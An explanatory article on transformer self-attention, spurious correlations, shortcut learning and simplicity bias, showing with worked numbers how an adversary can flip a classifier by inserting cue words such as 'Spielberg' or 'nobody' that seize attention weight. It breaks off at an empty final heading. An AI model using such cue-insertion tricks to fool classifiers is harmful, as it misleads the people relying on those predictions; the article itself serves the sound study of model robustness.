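# Transformer self-attention and why learned token correlations can fail on adversarial inputs

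## How self-attention weighs tokens

A transformer is a neural network that makes predictions from text by mixing information between the words of its input through a series of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for large language models. The mixing step is called self-attention. For each word, it computes a set of proportions over the words of the text, then builds a new description of the word by blending their descriptions in those proportions. The proportions depend on matrices of numbers, which training adjusts in whatever way improves predictions on the training data.

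This weighting of tokens is the starting point for a common account of why transformers sometimes fail on inputs that any person would read correctly. On this account, training ties certain words to certain answers, self-attention gives those words a large share of the weight, and anyone can make the model answer wrongly by writing a text in which those words mislead. The account combines a claim about training data with a claim about the architecture, and one could be true without the other.

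### From text to vectors

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein, including three for "Energieinhalt".

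The network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that initially describes the token. It looks up the embedding in a large matrix, where token number 4,000 has row 4,000. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, gives the sizes for two open models. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers per embedding, so its matrix contains roughly a billion numbers. Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 tokens and 5,376 numbers per embedding.

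A lookup gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, which is not enough for many words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, an earlier draft of the same textbook, compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with a version that ends in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but its embedding is identical in both. Self-attention brings information about the chicken or the road into the vector for "it".

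### Queries, keys and values

A self-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents the token as the one being updated, and the key represents it as a possible source of information for other tokens. The layer compares queries with keys to determine how much each source contributes. The value is the content that the source contributes. Serret likens this to a database, which returns the value whose key equals the query. Attention instead returns a weighted average of all the values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query well.

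In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors of all the tokens, one row per token. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The symbol d is the number of entries in a query or key vector. Softmax turns each row of the table into positive proportions that sum to one, and multiplying by V adds up the value vectors in those proportions.

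Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a manageable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows with √d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would make softmax's gradients extremely small, which would slow learning. In their model d was 64, so they divided each dot product by 8.

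Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, when the layer updates "film" in the three-token phrase "a dull film", the scores after division by √d might be 2 for "dull", 1 for "film" itself and 0 for "a".

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dull | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
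| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

An attention weight is the share of one token's update that comes from another token or from the token itself. Here two-thirds of the update to "film" comes from "dull", which makes sense for a model that has to judge the film. If the value vectors were (1, 0) for "dull", (0, 1) for "film" and (1, 1) for "a", the weighted sum would be (0.76, 0.33). The arithmetic is the same for real value vectors, which have many more entries.

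Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. No finite score, however low, gives a weight of exactly zero. Because the weights sum to 1, raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. If the score of "a" rose from 0 to 3 and the other two scores stayed the same, the weight of "a" would rise to 0.67 and the weight of "dull" would fall to 0.24. Scaling the scores makes the weights less concentrated. Without it, the scores at d = 64 would be 16, 8 and 0, and "dull" would get more than 99.9% of the weight.

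### The rest of the network

A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. For each token, it joined their outputs into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplied that vector by another learned matrix. Having several heads lets a token draw on different sources for different purposes, whereas a single head would have to average them.

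The formula doesn't include word order, so without some further signal, each word would get the same new vector in "man bites dog" as in "dog bites man." Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each embedding a position vector made of sine and cosine values at different frequencies. They also tried position vectors learned in training and got nearly identical results. More complex schemes represent the distance between two tokens directly, often inside each layer's attention computation.

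After attention, a small network called a feed-forward layer transforms each token's vector separately. In the original model, this layer expanded the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and compressed the result back to 512. The transformer adds the output of each step, attention and feed-forward, to the token's existing vector. It also rescales the vectors to keep their numbers in a range suited to training.

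Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only one of these components that takes in information from other tokens. The others operate on one position at a time, so whenever a prediction at one position depends on a word elsewhere in the text, that word's influence has passed through attention.

Models stack many such layers, from 12 in small ones to 96 in the largest version of GPT-3, and some later models have more. From the second layer on, each vector mixes information from several tokens, so a large weight on the position of "dull" also covers information from other tokens. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a prediction.

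### Label training and next-token training

What happens at the top of the stack depends on the task. Research on adversarial failures uses two settings.

In the first, the model predicts a label for a whole text. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a transformer of the same name, established the usual method. The input begins with a special classification token that stands for no word. Each token can draw on all the others, both before and after it. The developers first pretrain the model to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. Then they attach a small output layer to the final vector of the classification token and adjust all the model's parameters on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Typical tasks are sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI), where the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis).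 For NLI, the model receives both sentences as one sequence, so words in the hypothesis can draw directly on words in the premise.

This method is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same way of turning the classification token's final vector into a probability for each label, in a single pass through the network. It also cites evidence that this vector is a bottleneck, because it lacks useful information held in other tokens and earlier layers.

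In the second setting, the model predicts the next token. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because otherwise the model could copy the answer during training. A mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. A final layer converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after the words "so long and thanks for". To write text, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats.

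Current language models are first trained to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. They then undergo instruction tuning on examples of requests and answers, training on human preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A user can also have such a model classify a sentence by typing it, asking for its sentiment, and taking the model's next words as the label. Jurafsky and Martin date the shift from purpose-built classifiers to prompting to 2019. A finding about fine-tuned classifiers may therefore not hold for a prompted language model, which has not been trained on that particular set of labels.

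Label training and next-token pretraining both use cross-entropy loss to measure error. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label or token. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

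### What "relevant" means to an attention head

The query and key matrices are among those parameters, so the loss also shapes the attention scores. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived how this works for a single head that feeds an output layer directly. Write αⱼ for the attention weight on token j, and bⱼ for the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew. The effect of the score sⱼ on the loss L is then

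∂L/∂sⱼ = αⱼ (bⱼ − b̄)

where b̄ is the average of the b's over all tokens, weighted by attention. Training moves each score against its gradient. A score therefore rises when bⱼ is below the average, that is, when extra weight on that token would lower the loss by more than extra weight on a typical one.

Suppose that in "a dull film" only "dull" helps the prediction, with b at −1 for "dull" and 0 for the other two tokens. The attention-weighted average of b is −0.67, and the gradients are −0.22 for "dull", +0.16 for "film" and +0.06 for "a". The next training step therefore raises the score of "dull" and lowers the others. The value vectors also change, in the direction that reduces the errors of the tokens that attend to them most. This makes "dull" more useful, so its score rises again. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop in which attention and content specialise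 together.

The derivation covers only one head, to first order, while a full transformer has many heads and layers, but it is still a good guide to what the training signal contains. The quantity bⱼ depends only on the loss, and no term measures whether a word bears on the meaning of the sentence. If a director's name lowered the training loss as much as "dull" does, the same formula would raise its score in the same way.

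### When a useful word misleads

A sentiment classifier can lower its loss by using directors' names. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a simple classifier that labels single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then inspected the words it relied on most. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted strongly towards a positive label, but so did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews. The name of the action star Steven Seagal counted more towards a negative label than the word "failure" did.

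All of these words are cues, surface features of the input that help predict the label. Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if the word would be expected, all else being equal, to help determine the label. They test this by looking for closely matching contexts. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and "it works under the direction of kevin" both come from positive sentences, so the name seems to make no difference. By contrast, a context with "refreshing" is positive, while its closest match, with "rare" in the same place, is negative.

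The link between "Spielberg" and praise is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but does not make the label correct. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which exist in a model only if it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Informal usage often blurs the two. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task and not on the correlation's strength, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. If the task were to identify reviews of Spielberg's films, the model would be right to rely on his name.

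*CausalSent* (2025) reports that in a well-known collection of IMDB film reviews, the word "love" is associated with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label. Often that is because the reviewer loved the film. But "a love story without a spark" also contains the word, and a classifier that relies on it too heavily will probably misclassify that sentence.

Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut, because developers usually split one body of data at random into training and test parts, so both contain the same correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically, a difference called a distribution shift. In Wang and Culotta's example, Spielberg makes a bad film. Reviewers write sentences like "Spielberg's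 new film is dull", and the classifier may label them positive because of his name, even though nobody is trying to fool it.

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make the model err, although the correct answer is clear to a person. For example, someone who had noticed the classifier's habit might write "Not even Spielberg could have saved this film", a plainly negative sentence that includes the name to push the prediction toward positive. Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as tests on the worst-case shifted data for a particular model. Under an ordinary distribution shift, misleading sentences appear only as often as they naturally occur, but an attacker can make every sentence misleading.

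Transformers also pick up such cues. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) studied fine-tuned classifiers using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and found "Spielberg" grouped with words that genuinely mark a positive review. Geirhos and colleagues cite a test in which BERT had to find the correct line of argument and could score above chance just from the presence of the word "not".

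The Spielberg sentence shows one way learned correlations could cause adversarial failures, but nothing above establishes that they cause the failures researchers observe. Some failures may have other causes. For example, a misspelling can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, and the model may then err even though no cue points to the wrong answer. The most direct test is to remove the correlation from the training data and retrain the model. If the failure disappears, the correlation contributed to it.

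In a transformer classifier, "Spielberg" can affect the label only through self-attention, since no other component moves information from the name to the classification token. This doesn't show that attention causes the model to rely on the name, because attention carries useful words the same way, and models without attention learn the same cues. Wang and Culotta found the Spielberg effect in a logistic regression on word counts, which has no attention and ignores word order. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, also without attention, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, each shape always appeared in the same two corners. The network learned the corners, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

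Architecture can still make a difference. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every location, could not have taken that shortcut. Attention might also matter, either by making some shortcuts easier to learn or by making a model's output easier to change once it has learned them. To show that, researchers would have to train networks with and without attention on the same data and find that the ones with attention fail more, or alter the attention inside a trained model and see the failures change.

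## Why training favours cues that predict the label

Training rewards any cue that, on balance, moves probability toward the correct label. The reward for a single cue is easy to calculate.

### What a cue is worth

Suppose an NLI dataset has equal numbers of entailment, contradiction and neutral examples, where neutral means that the premise neither implies nor rules out the hypothesis. The word "nobody" appears in 1,000 of the hypotheses, of which 800 are labelled contradiction, 100 entailment and 100 neutral. Real NLI datasets contain associations like this one, partly because people often use a negation when they write a contradiction.

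A model that knows only that the labels are equally common can do no better than give each a probability of 1/3. Its loss is −ln(1/3) = 1.10 nats per example (the nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that also registers "nobody" does best by matching the observed frequencies, with 0.8 for contradiction and 0.1 for each of the others. Its average loss on these examples is

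−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64 nats

The word therefore saves 0.46 nats on every example that contains it, before the model has made any use of the premise.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) breaks this saving down by label. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ P(label | word) / P(label) ]

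The PMI between "nobody" and contradiction is ln(0.8 / 0.333) = 0.88. For each of the other labels it is ln(0.1 / 0.333) = −1.20. Averaging these values in the proportions 80%, 10% and 10% gives 0.46 nats, which equals how much the cue reduces the loss. But PMI doesn't account for how common a word is. A word that occurs only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, has a PMI of 1.10 with that label, higher than "nobody" has, but using it reduces the loss on only one example.

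A model that could work out every label from the meaning would gain almost nothing from "nobody", because its loss would already be close to zero. Cues reduce the loss only while the model is uncertain about the meaning, as it is early in training and on difficult sentences later. Suppose the rest of the sentence pair leads the model to give entailment 60% and the other two labels 20% each. The cue is eight times as common in contradictions as in entailments. If it is otherwise independent of the rest of the evidence, it changes the odds from 3 to 1 for entailment to 8 to 3 for contradiction, and the model answers "contradiction" with a probability of 67%. If the model had instead given entailment 95% and split the rest equally, entailment would still be the most likely label, at 81%.

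On data like the training data, this is the correct way to combine the evidence. It fails when someone changes how often the cue appears with each label. An adversary might pair the premise "The stadium was empty" with the hypothesis "Nobody was in the stadium", an obvious entailment. If the adversary uses "nobody" only in entailments and neutral examples, a rule that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears falls from 80% accuracy to zero. A model that still assigns a probability of 0.8 to contradiction and 0.1 to each other label has a loss of 2.30 nats on these inputs, more than twice that of a model that ignores the word. A model that combines the cue with evidence from the sentences' meaning fails only where that evidence is weak, but an adversary can search for such sentences.

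### Easy features and predictive features

Neural networks favour features that predict the label, but they also favour features that are easy to extract from the input, so they can rely on a cue more than its statistics justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties predictivity and availability, and uses artificial datasets that vary each one separately. Every input was a list of 100 numbers that blended two hidden features. The sign of the "core" feature matched the label 90% of the time. The sign of the "shortcut" feature matched it no more often, but the researchers made this feature more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did.

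When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. With the shortcut scaled up 64-fold, they relied on it too heavily even when it was right only 85% of the time. Adding layers increased the bias, while linear models showed little of it. Hermann and colleagues proved, with some approximations, that very wide two-layer networks have the bias when their units set negative numbers to zero, as the units in many networks do, but not when their units are linear. They found the same preference in an image classifier when the shortcut was the larger of two shapes.

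These controlled tests used neither transformers nor text. Still, a cue word is probably a highly available feature because it is a single token with its own embedding, whereas a contradiction between two sentences depends on how several words in one relate to several in the other. Availability and predictiveness are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label.

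Learning an easy feature can also slow the learning of a harder one. Under cross-entropy loss, each example pushes up the score of its correct label with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that label. At the start, the push is 0.67 for each of the 1,000 "nobody" examples. Once the model has learned the cue, the push is 0.2 for the contradictions and 0.9 for the rest. The average is then 0.34, so the model has lost about half of the training signal that could have taught it to compare the sentences.

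*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and derived it for a simplified network, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a starker example, in which a two-layer network with 500 hidden units sorts points on a plane into two classes. When horizontal position alone could separate the classes, the network learned to use only horizontal position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. In the separable case, longer training, the usual regularisation methods and a different optimiser all failed to make the network use both.

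Most cues in text have exceptions, as in the second case. The 200 examples in which "nobody" misleads are only a fifth of the total, but they now supply more than half of the remaining gradient. The model can reduce its loss on them by learning to compare the sentences, but a large enough network can also memorise them one by one, which does not help it with new sentences. Gradient starvation is therefore most dangerous when a cue has few or no exceptions.

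Researchers often call these effects simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to settle on simple functions among those that fit the training data. In language, one measure of simplicity is how many tokens a pattern involves. In "not a dull film", "dull" alone suggests a negative review, and only "not" and "dull" together give the right answer. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a text dataset that kept only interactions among at most a chosen number of tokens. They found that transformers learn interactions among few tokens first, and that error on these levels off while the network continues to learn interactions among more tokens. Transformers would therefore learn a rule based on one cue word early, but the same result implies that they can move on to more complex rules if those rules reduce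 training error.

Simplicity bias depends on a network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it to design choices that the field reached by trial and error, especially the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit). It concludes that the bias works very well on average, though not for every task.

### How attention settles on a token

Agarwal and colleagues' gradient gives the direction of a single training step. In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed a whole course of training in a transformer with one attention layer and one output layer that predicts the next token. They divided the tokens in the context into distinct tokens, which each occur with only one next token, and common tokens, such as "the" or "this", which occur with several. When training starts from uniform attention, the attention scores of distinct tokens rise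 throughout. If there is only one common token, and at least one of the possible next tokens has a distinct token of its own, the common token's score falls.

Distinct tokens also compete with one another, and frequency decides the winner. Let R be the ratio between the total attention on the more frequent of two distinct tokens and the total on the less frequent one. If all scores start at zero, then

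R(t)² − 1 = (R(0)² − 1) · e^(2Δ)

where Δ is the rise in the score of the more frequent token since the start. If the two tokens fill 30% and 10% of the context, R begins at 3. By the time the score of the first token has risen by 0.69, which makes e^(2Δ) equal to 4, R is about 5.7. A modest lead in frequency has become a large lead in attention.

This process slows before one token receives all the attention. As the output layer learns to predict correctly, the error that drives the attention scores shrinks, and growth slows from polynomial to logarithmic in the number of training steps. In practice the attention pattern freezes, which is the "snap" of the title. Tian and colleagues trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on Wikipedia text and saw attention in the first layer become sparse and then freeze.

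The proofs make strong assumptions. The model has one head and no information about word order, its inputs are extremely long, and its output layer learns much faster than its attention layer. Each next token determines which token comes last in the context, and the contexts of different next tokens overlap only slightly. The definition of a distinct token is also strict. "Nobody" in the NLI example occurs with all three labels, so it would count as a common token, and under the theorem attention would shift from it to any token that occurred with only one label. *Scan and Snap* therefore supports the idea that attention grows toward perfect cues, but not that it must grow toward an 80% cue. The gradient from Agarwal and colleagues does not require a perfect cue, so it can also raise the score of an 80% cue.

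In a small dataset, a cue that is right 80% of the time can easily appear to be always right. If "nobody" occurred in only five training examples, the chance that all five were contradictions would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 20 examples it would be about 1%. Tian and colleagues also conclude from their theory that a large dataset suppresses spurious tokens that seem distinct in a small one.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) report another effect of dataset size in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They generated sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions, most strongly on the first and least on the third, and trained a single-layer transformer with three heads on them. By step 60, all three heads had concentrated on the first group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended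 to a different group. With less data, training went through fewer of these stages. A model trained on only 600 sequences gave almost no weight to the third group, even after it had begun to fit noise.

All three groups in this experiment helped to determine the next token, so the model that stopped early had missed useful patterns but had not learned a spurious one. If the strongest pattern in a dataset were a spurious cue, the same dynamics would lead every head to learn it first, and with a small dataset the heads might never learn the other patterns. This extension to cue words is a conjecture, because Yüksel and colleagues studied patterns of position instead of particular words, and proved their results only for a simplified regression version of the task.

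Later work gives some support to the assumption in *Scan and Snap* that the output layer learns first. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, analysed a one-head transformer without word order on a task close to finding a cue word. The model has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, which it must discover from labelled examples. When they trained both layers together, the output layer singled out the symbol before attention did. They proved that the model solves the task after one training step on the output layer, one on attention, and then further training of the output layer. Training only one of the layers fails for at least some symbols, and so does taking one attention step first. The reason is that the attention gradient depends on the output weights. If those weights are all zero, for example, moving attention between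 tokens does not change the prediction, so the gradient is zero too.

This order of events means that, at least in this small model, self-attention strengthens reliance on a cue that the output layer has already learned. While attention is still uniform, the model averages its tokens, much as a word-count classifier does, and the output layer learns to associate a symbol with a label from that average. Attention then concentrates on the symbol, which strengthens the association.

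### The bias toward low sensitivity

A separate line of theory concerns which functions transformers tend to learn, regardless of the route training takes. This work mostly uses bit strings as inputs and measures a function's simplicity by its sensitivity. The sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually. Average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs. The table gives values for three standard functions on 100-bit strings.

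| Function | Output | Average sensitivity | Inputs where some single flip changes the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARITY | Whether the number of 1s is even | 100 | 100% |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are 1 | about 8 | about 16% |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 | 100% |

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. With random weights and no training, the transformers were much more likely to compute functions of low sensitivity, although the gap narrowed with the random weights that developers use in practice. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended much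 lower in the transformers. It also rose in both when they were trained on two sets of film reviews.

The bias can be a great advantage when some training labels are wrong. Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained the networks on functions that depend on only a few of the bits, and gave 10% of the training examples the wrong label. The transformers recovered the true function almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings. The same bias could be harmful when the simple rule is a spurious cue. Examples in which the cue misleads are then exceptions to the rule, much like mislabelled examples, and a model that tends not to fit exceptions may not learn from the ones that could have corrected it.

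*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation for the bias. When an attention head spreads its attention over n tokens, changing one token moves the head's output by only about 1/n. To compute PARITY, a transformer has to magnify these differences until each can reverse the answer. It can do this by dividing by a very small number when it rescales its vectors, but then a slight change in the parameters upsets the result. Hahn and Rofin proved that, on long inputs, a tiny random change to the parameters substantially alters the output of a highly sensitive transformer. For outputs of +1 and −1, the average squared change is at least roughly the average sensitivity divided by n. This ratio is 1 for PARITY and shrinks toward zero for MAJORITY and FIRST as inputs grow. Parameter settings that compute PARITY are therefore isolated points that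 training has difficulty finding and keeping.

The proof assumes that the network is wide relative to its depth and answers in a single pass. A model that can write out intermediate steps does not have this limitation, because it can track the parity one bit at a time. The theory therefore describes a fine-tuned classifier better than a language model that reasons at length before it answers.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied the number of strings at each level of sensitivity, not just the average. They proved that, with probability 1, a transformer with randomly chosen parameters has many strings of sensitivity zero, meaning that no single flip changes the output, once its inputs are long enough. A Boolean function picked at random has at least one such string only about 63% of the time.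 PARITY has none, so almost no parameter setting can compute it on very long inputs.

FIRST also has no zero-sensitivity strings, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. It is the bit-string version of a one-word cue, since its output depends on a single token. The theorem does not rule out real models learning such rules, because it applies only to very long inputs. For a transformer with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, the guarantee cannot hold for inputs shorter than about 310 bits, because it would require more zero-sensitivity strings than there are strings of that length. In experiments at moderate lengths, Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learned FIRST reliably.

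### When noise favours the simpler rule

A preference for simple functions does no harm if the true rule is simple, or if the data clearly rule out every simpler alternative. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the data do not clearly rule them out. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then randomly flipped some of the bits before showing the string to the model. After training, they tested the model on clean strings.

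Noise of this kind changes which rule is best. Suppose the label is 1 only when four particular bits are all 1, and the noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. If all four bits are 1 in the noisy string, the chance that they were all 1 in the original is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the best guess is still 0, as it is for every other noisy string. A model that always answers 0 makes the fewest possible errors on the noisy data, but it has a sensitivity of zero and has learned nothing about the rule. On clean strings it is right 94% of the time, but wrong whenever the label is 1.

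PARITY and MAJORITY on an odd number of bits are exceptions, because their true rules are also the best rules for noisy data. On majorities of three or five relevant bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Usually, though, the two rules differ. Peters and colleagues proved that, for random functions on long strings, the best rule for noisy data is on average less sensitive than the true one. They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but generally failed on clean data unless the two rules were nearly the same.

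Those failures are not enough to show simplicity bias, because the simpler rule also made fewer errors on the noisy data, and any good learner would have moved toward it. The researchers therefore constructed a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive "trap" rule had almost equal error on noisy data. The transformers converged on the trap rule, but they learned the true rule when the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, though only within a narrow range of strengths for that term. This is good evidence that the bias determined the outcome. LSTMs also missed the true rule, because they memorised the training data, so the result does not show that the older architecture is safer.

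The noise in these experiments consisted of independent flips, at rates that Peters and colleagues note may be higher than any in natural data. Still, cues in text present a similar case. Ambiguous phrasing, errors and background knowledge that the model lacks all make the meaning of a sentence a noisy feature, while a cue word is usually easy to detect. If the meaning is noisy enough, a rule that relies on the cue can be both simpler and more accurate on the training data, even though it fails on inputs that a person finds clear.

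### Low sensitivity and robustness

Some researchers connect low sensitivity with robustness. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) extended the measure to real data by adding random noise to the embedding of one token, or to one patch of an image, and counting how often the prediction changed. On a paraphrase-detection dataset, the sensitivity was 0.15 for an LSTM and 0.002 for a RoBERTa-type transformer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it was 0.083 for a convolutional network and 0.005 for a transformer. A patch-based network without attention also scored 0.083, so dividing the image into patches does not explain the difference. The transformers were also more accurate on nearly all of the common image corruptions tested, such as blur, noise and bad weather, and training a transformer to be less sensitive improved its accuracy further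 on many of them.

None of these corruptions involved an adversary, and nor does the theory that Vasudeva and colleagues offer. Suppose each bit of a string stays as it is with probability ρ and is otherwise replaced by a random bit. They proved that the output of a function then changes with a probability of at most

½ (1 − ρ^(S²))

where S is the function's maximum sensitivity, the largest value at any input. FIRST has an S of 1. If ρ is 0.98, so that each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, the bound is 1%, and that is exactly how often the output of FIRST changes. An adversary, however, would not flip bits at random. Someone who may change only one of the 100 bits will choose the first, and will succeed on every input.

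Average sensitivity can rank functions in the wrong order for this purpose. MAJORITY's average sensitivity is about eight times that of FIRST, but an adversary with one flip can change its output only when the count of 1s is almost exactly balanced, on about 16% of strings. MAJORITY depends on all the bits, whereas FIRST depends on only one, like a classifier that relies on a single word. The share of inputs with a sensitivity of zero, which Kövér and colleagues study among other quantities, is the relevant measure against this adversary. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) also finds average sensitivity inadequate as a measure of simplicity, and proposes instead measuring how well the output withstands random noise across the whole input, though random noise is a poor model of an adversary who knows which word to change.

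One experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues comes close to an adversarial test. They trained a single attention layer on artificial sequences with two kinds of evidence for a binary label, either of which was enough to predict every training label. The first was a marker token, different for each label. The second was a larger group of tokens, most of which belonged to the correct label. In one dataset, the marker appeared three times, and the group had three tokens for the correct label and two for the other. In the second dataset, the marker appeared once, and the group had twelve tokens for the correct label and five for the other.

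The model learned the less sensitive rule each time. In the first dataset that was the marker rule, which had a sensitivity of zero because replacing any one of the three markers leaves two. In the second it was the vote. The researchers then swapped the markers in the test data for those of the opposite label. The model that had learned the vote kept its high accuracy, so here the bias toward less sensitive rules protected it. The model that had learned the marker rule fell to zero accuracy, even though its rule had the lowest possible sensitivity, because the sensitivity calculation replaces one token at a time and the test replaced all three markers.

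## How far a change of input can move attention

Swapping the markers in that experiment changed which tokens the model attended to. The effect of such a change depends partly on what a model has learned and partly on the arithmetic of attention, which is the same in every standard transformer. This arithmetic allows a single new token to receive most of the attention weight.

### Adding a fourth token

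Suppose someone changes "a dull film" to "a dull Spielberg film", and "Spielberg" gets a score of 4 when the layer updates "film". Each score depends only on the vectors of two tokens, so in the first layer the other scores stay at 2, 1 and 0, unless the shift in word positions changes them.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
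| dull | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Spielberg | 4 | 54.60 | – | 0.83 |

The score and value vector of "dull" are unchanged, but its attention weight has fallen by five-sixths. If the value vector of "Spielberg" were (−1, 1), the update to "film" would change from (0.76, 0.33) to (−0.70, 0.89).

The new token's share depends on its score s and on Z, the sum of the exponentials of the existing scores, which is 11.1 here:

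weight of the new token = eˢ / (eˢ + Z)

A score of 0 would give "Spielberg" 8% of the weight, 2.4 would give it half, and 6 would give it 97%. Each extra point multiplies the ratio of its weight to the other tokens' combined weight by 2.7.

Z grows with the length of the text, which makes the attack harder. Among 1,000 tokens that all score 0, a single token with a score of 4 gets only 5% of the weight, and it would need a score of 8.5 to get 83%. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the general rule that a token's lead in score must grow with the logarithm of the text's length to hold a fixed share of softmax attention. An attacker can also repeat the token. Ten copies with a score of 4 would together take 35% of the weight in the same text.

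Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no token's attention weight can exceed e^δ/n, where n is the number of tokens and δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With a finite vocabulary, δ has a fixed limit for any given model, so every softmax head must spread its attention thinly once the text is long enough. When the researchers gave the language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 across its attention heads. A gap of that size limits any one token to about 7% of a head's attention. But δ reached 14.8 in some heads, where the formula sets no useful limit. A long text therefore limits the weight of a single token in many heads, but not necessarily in all of them.

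### Why there is no global limit

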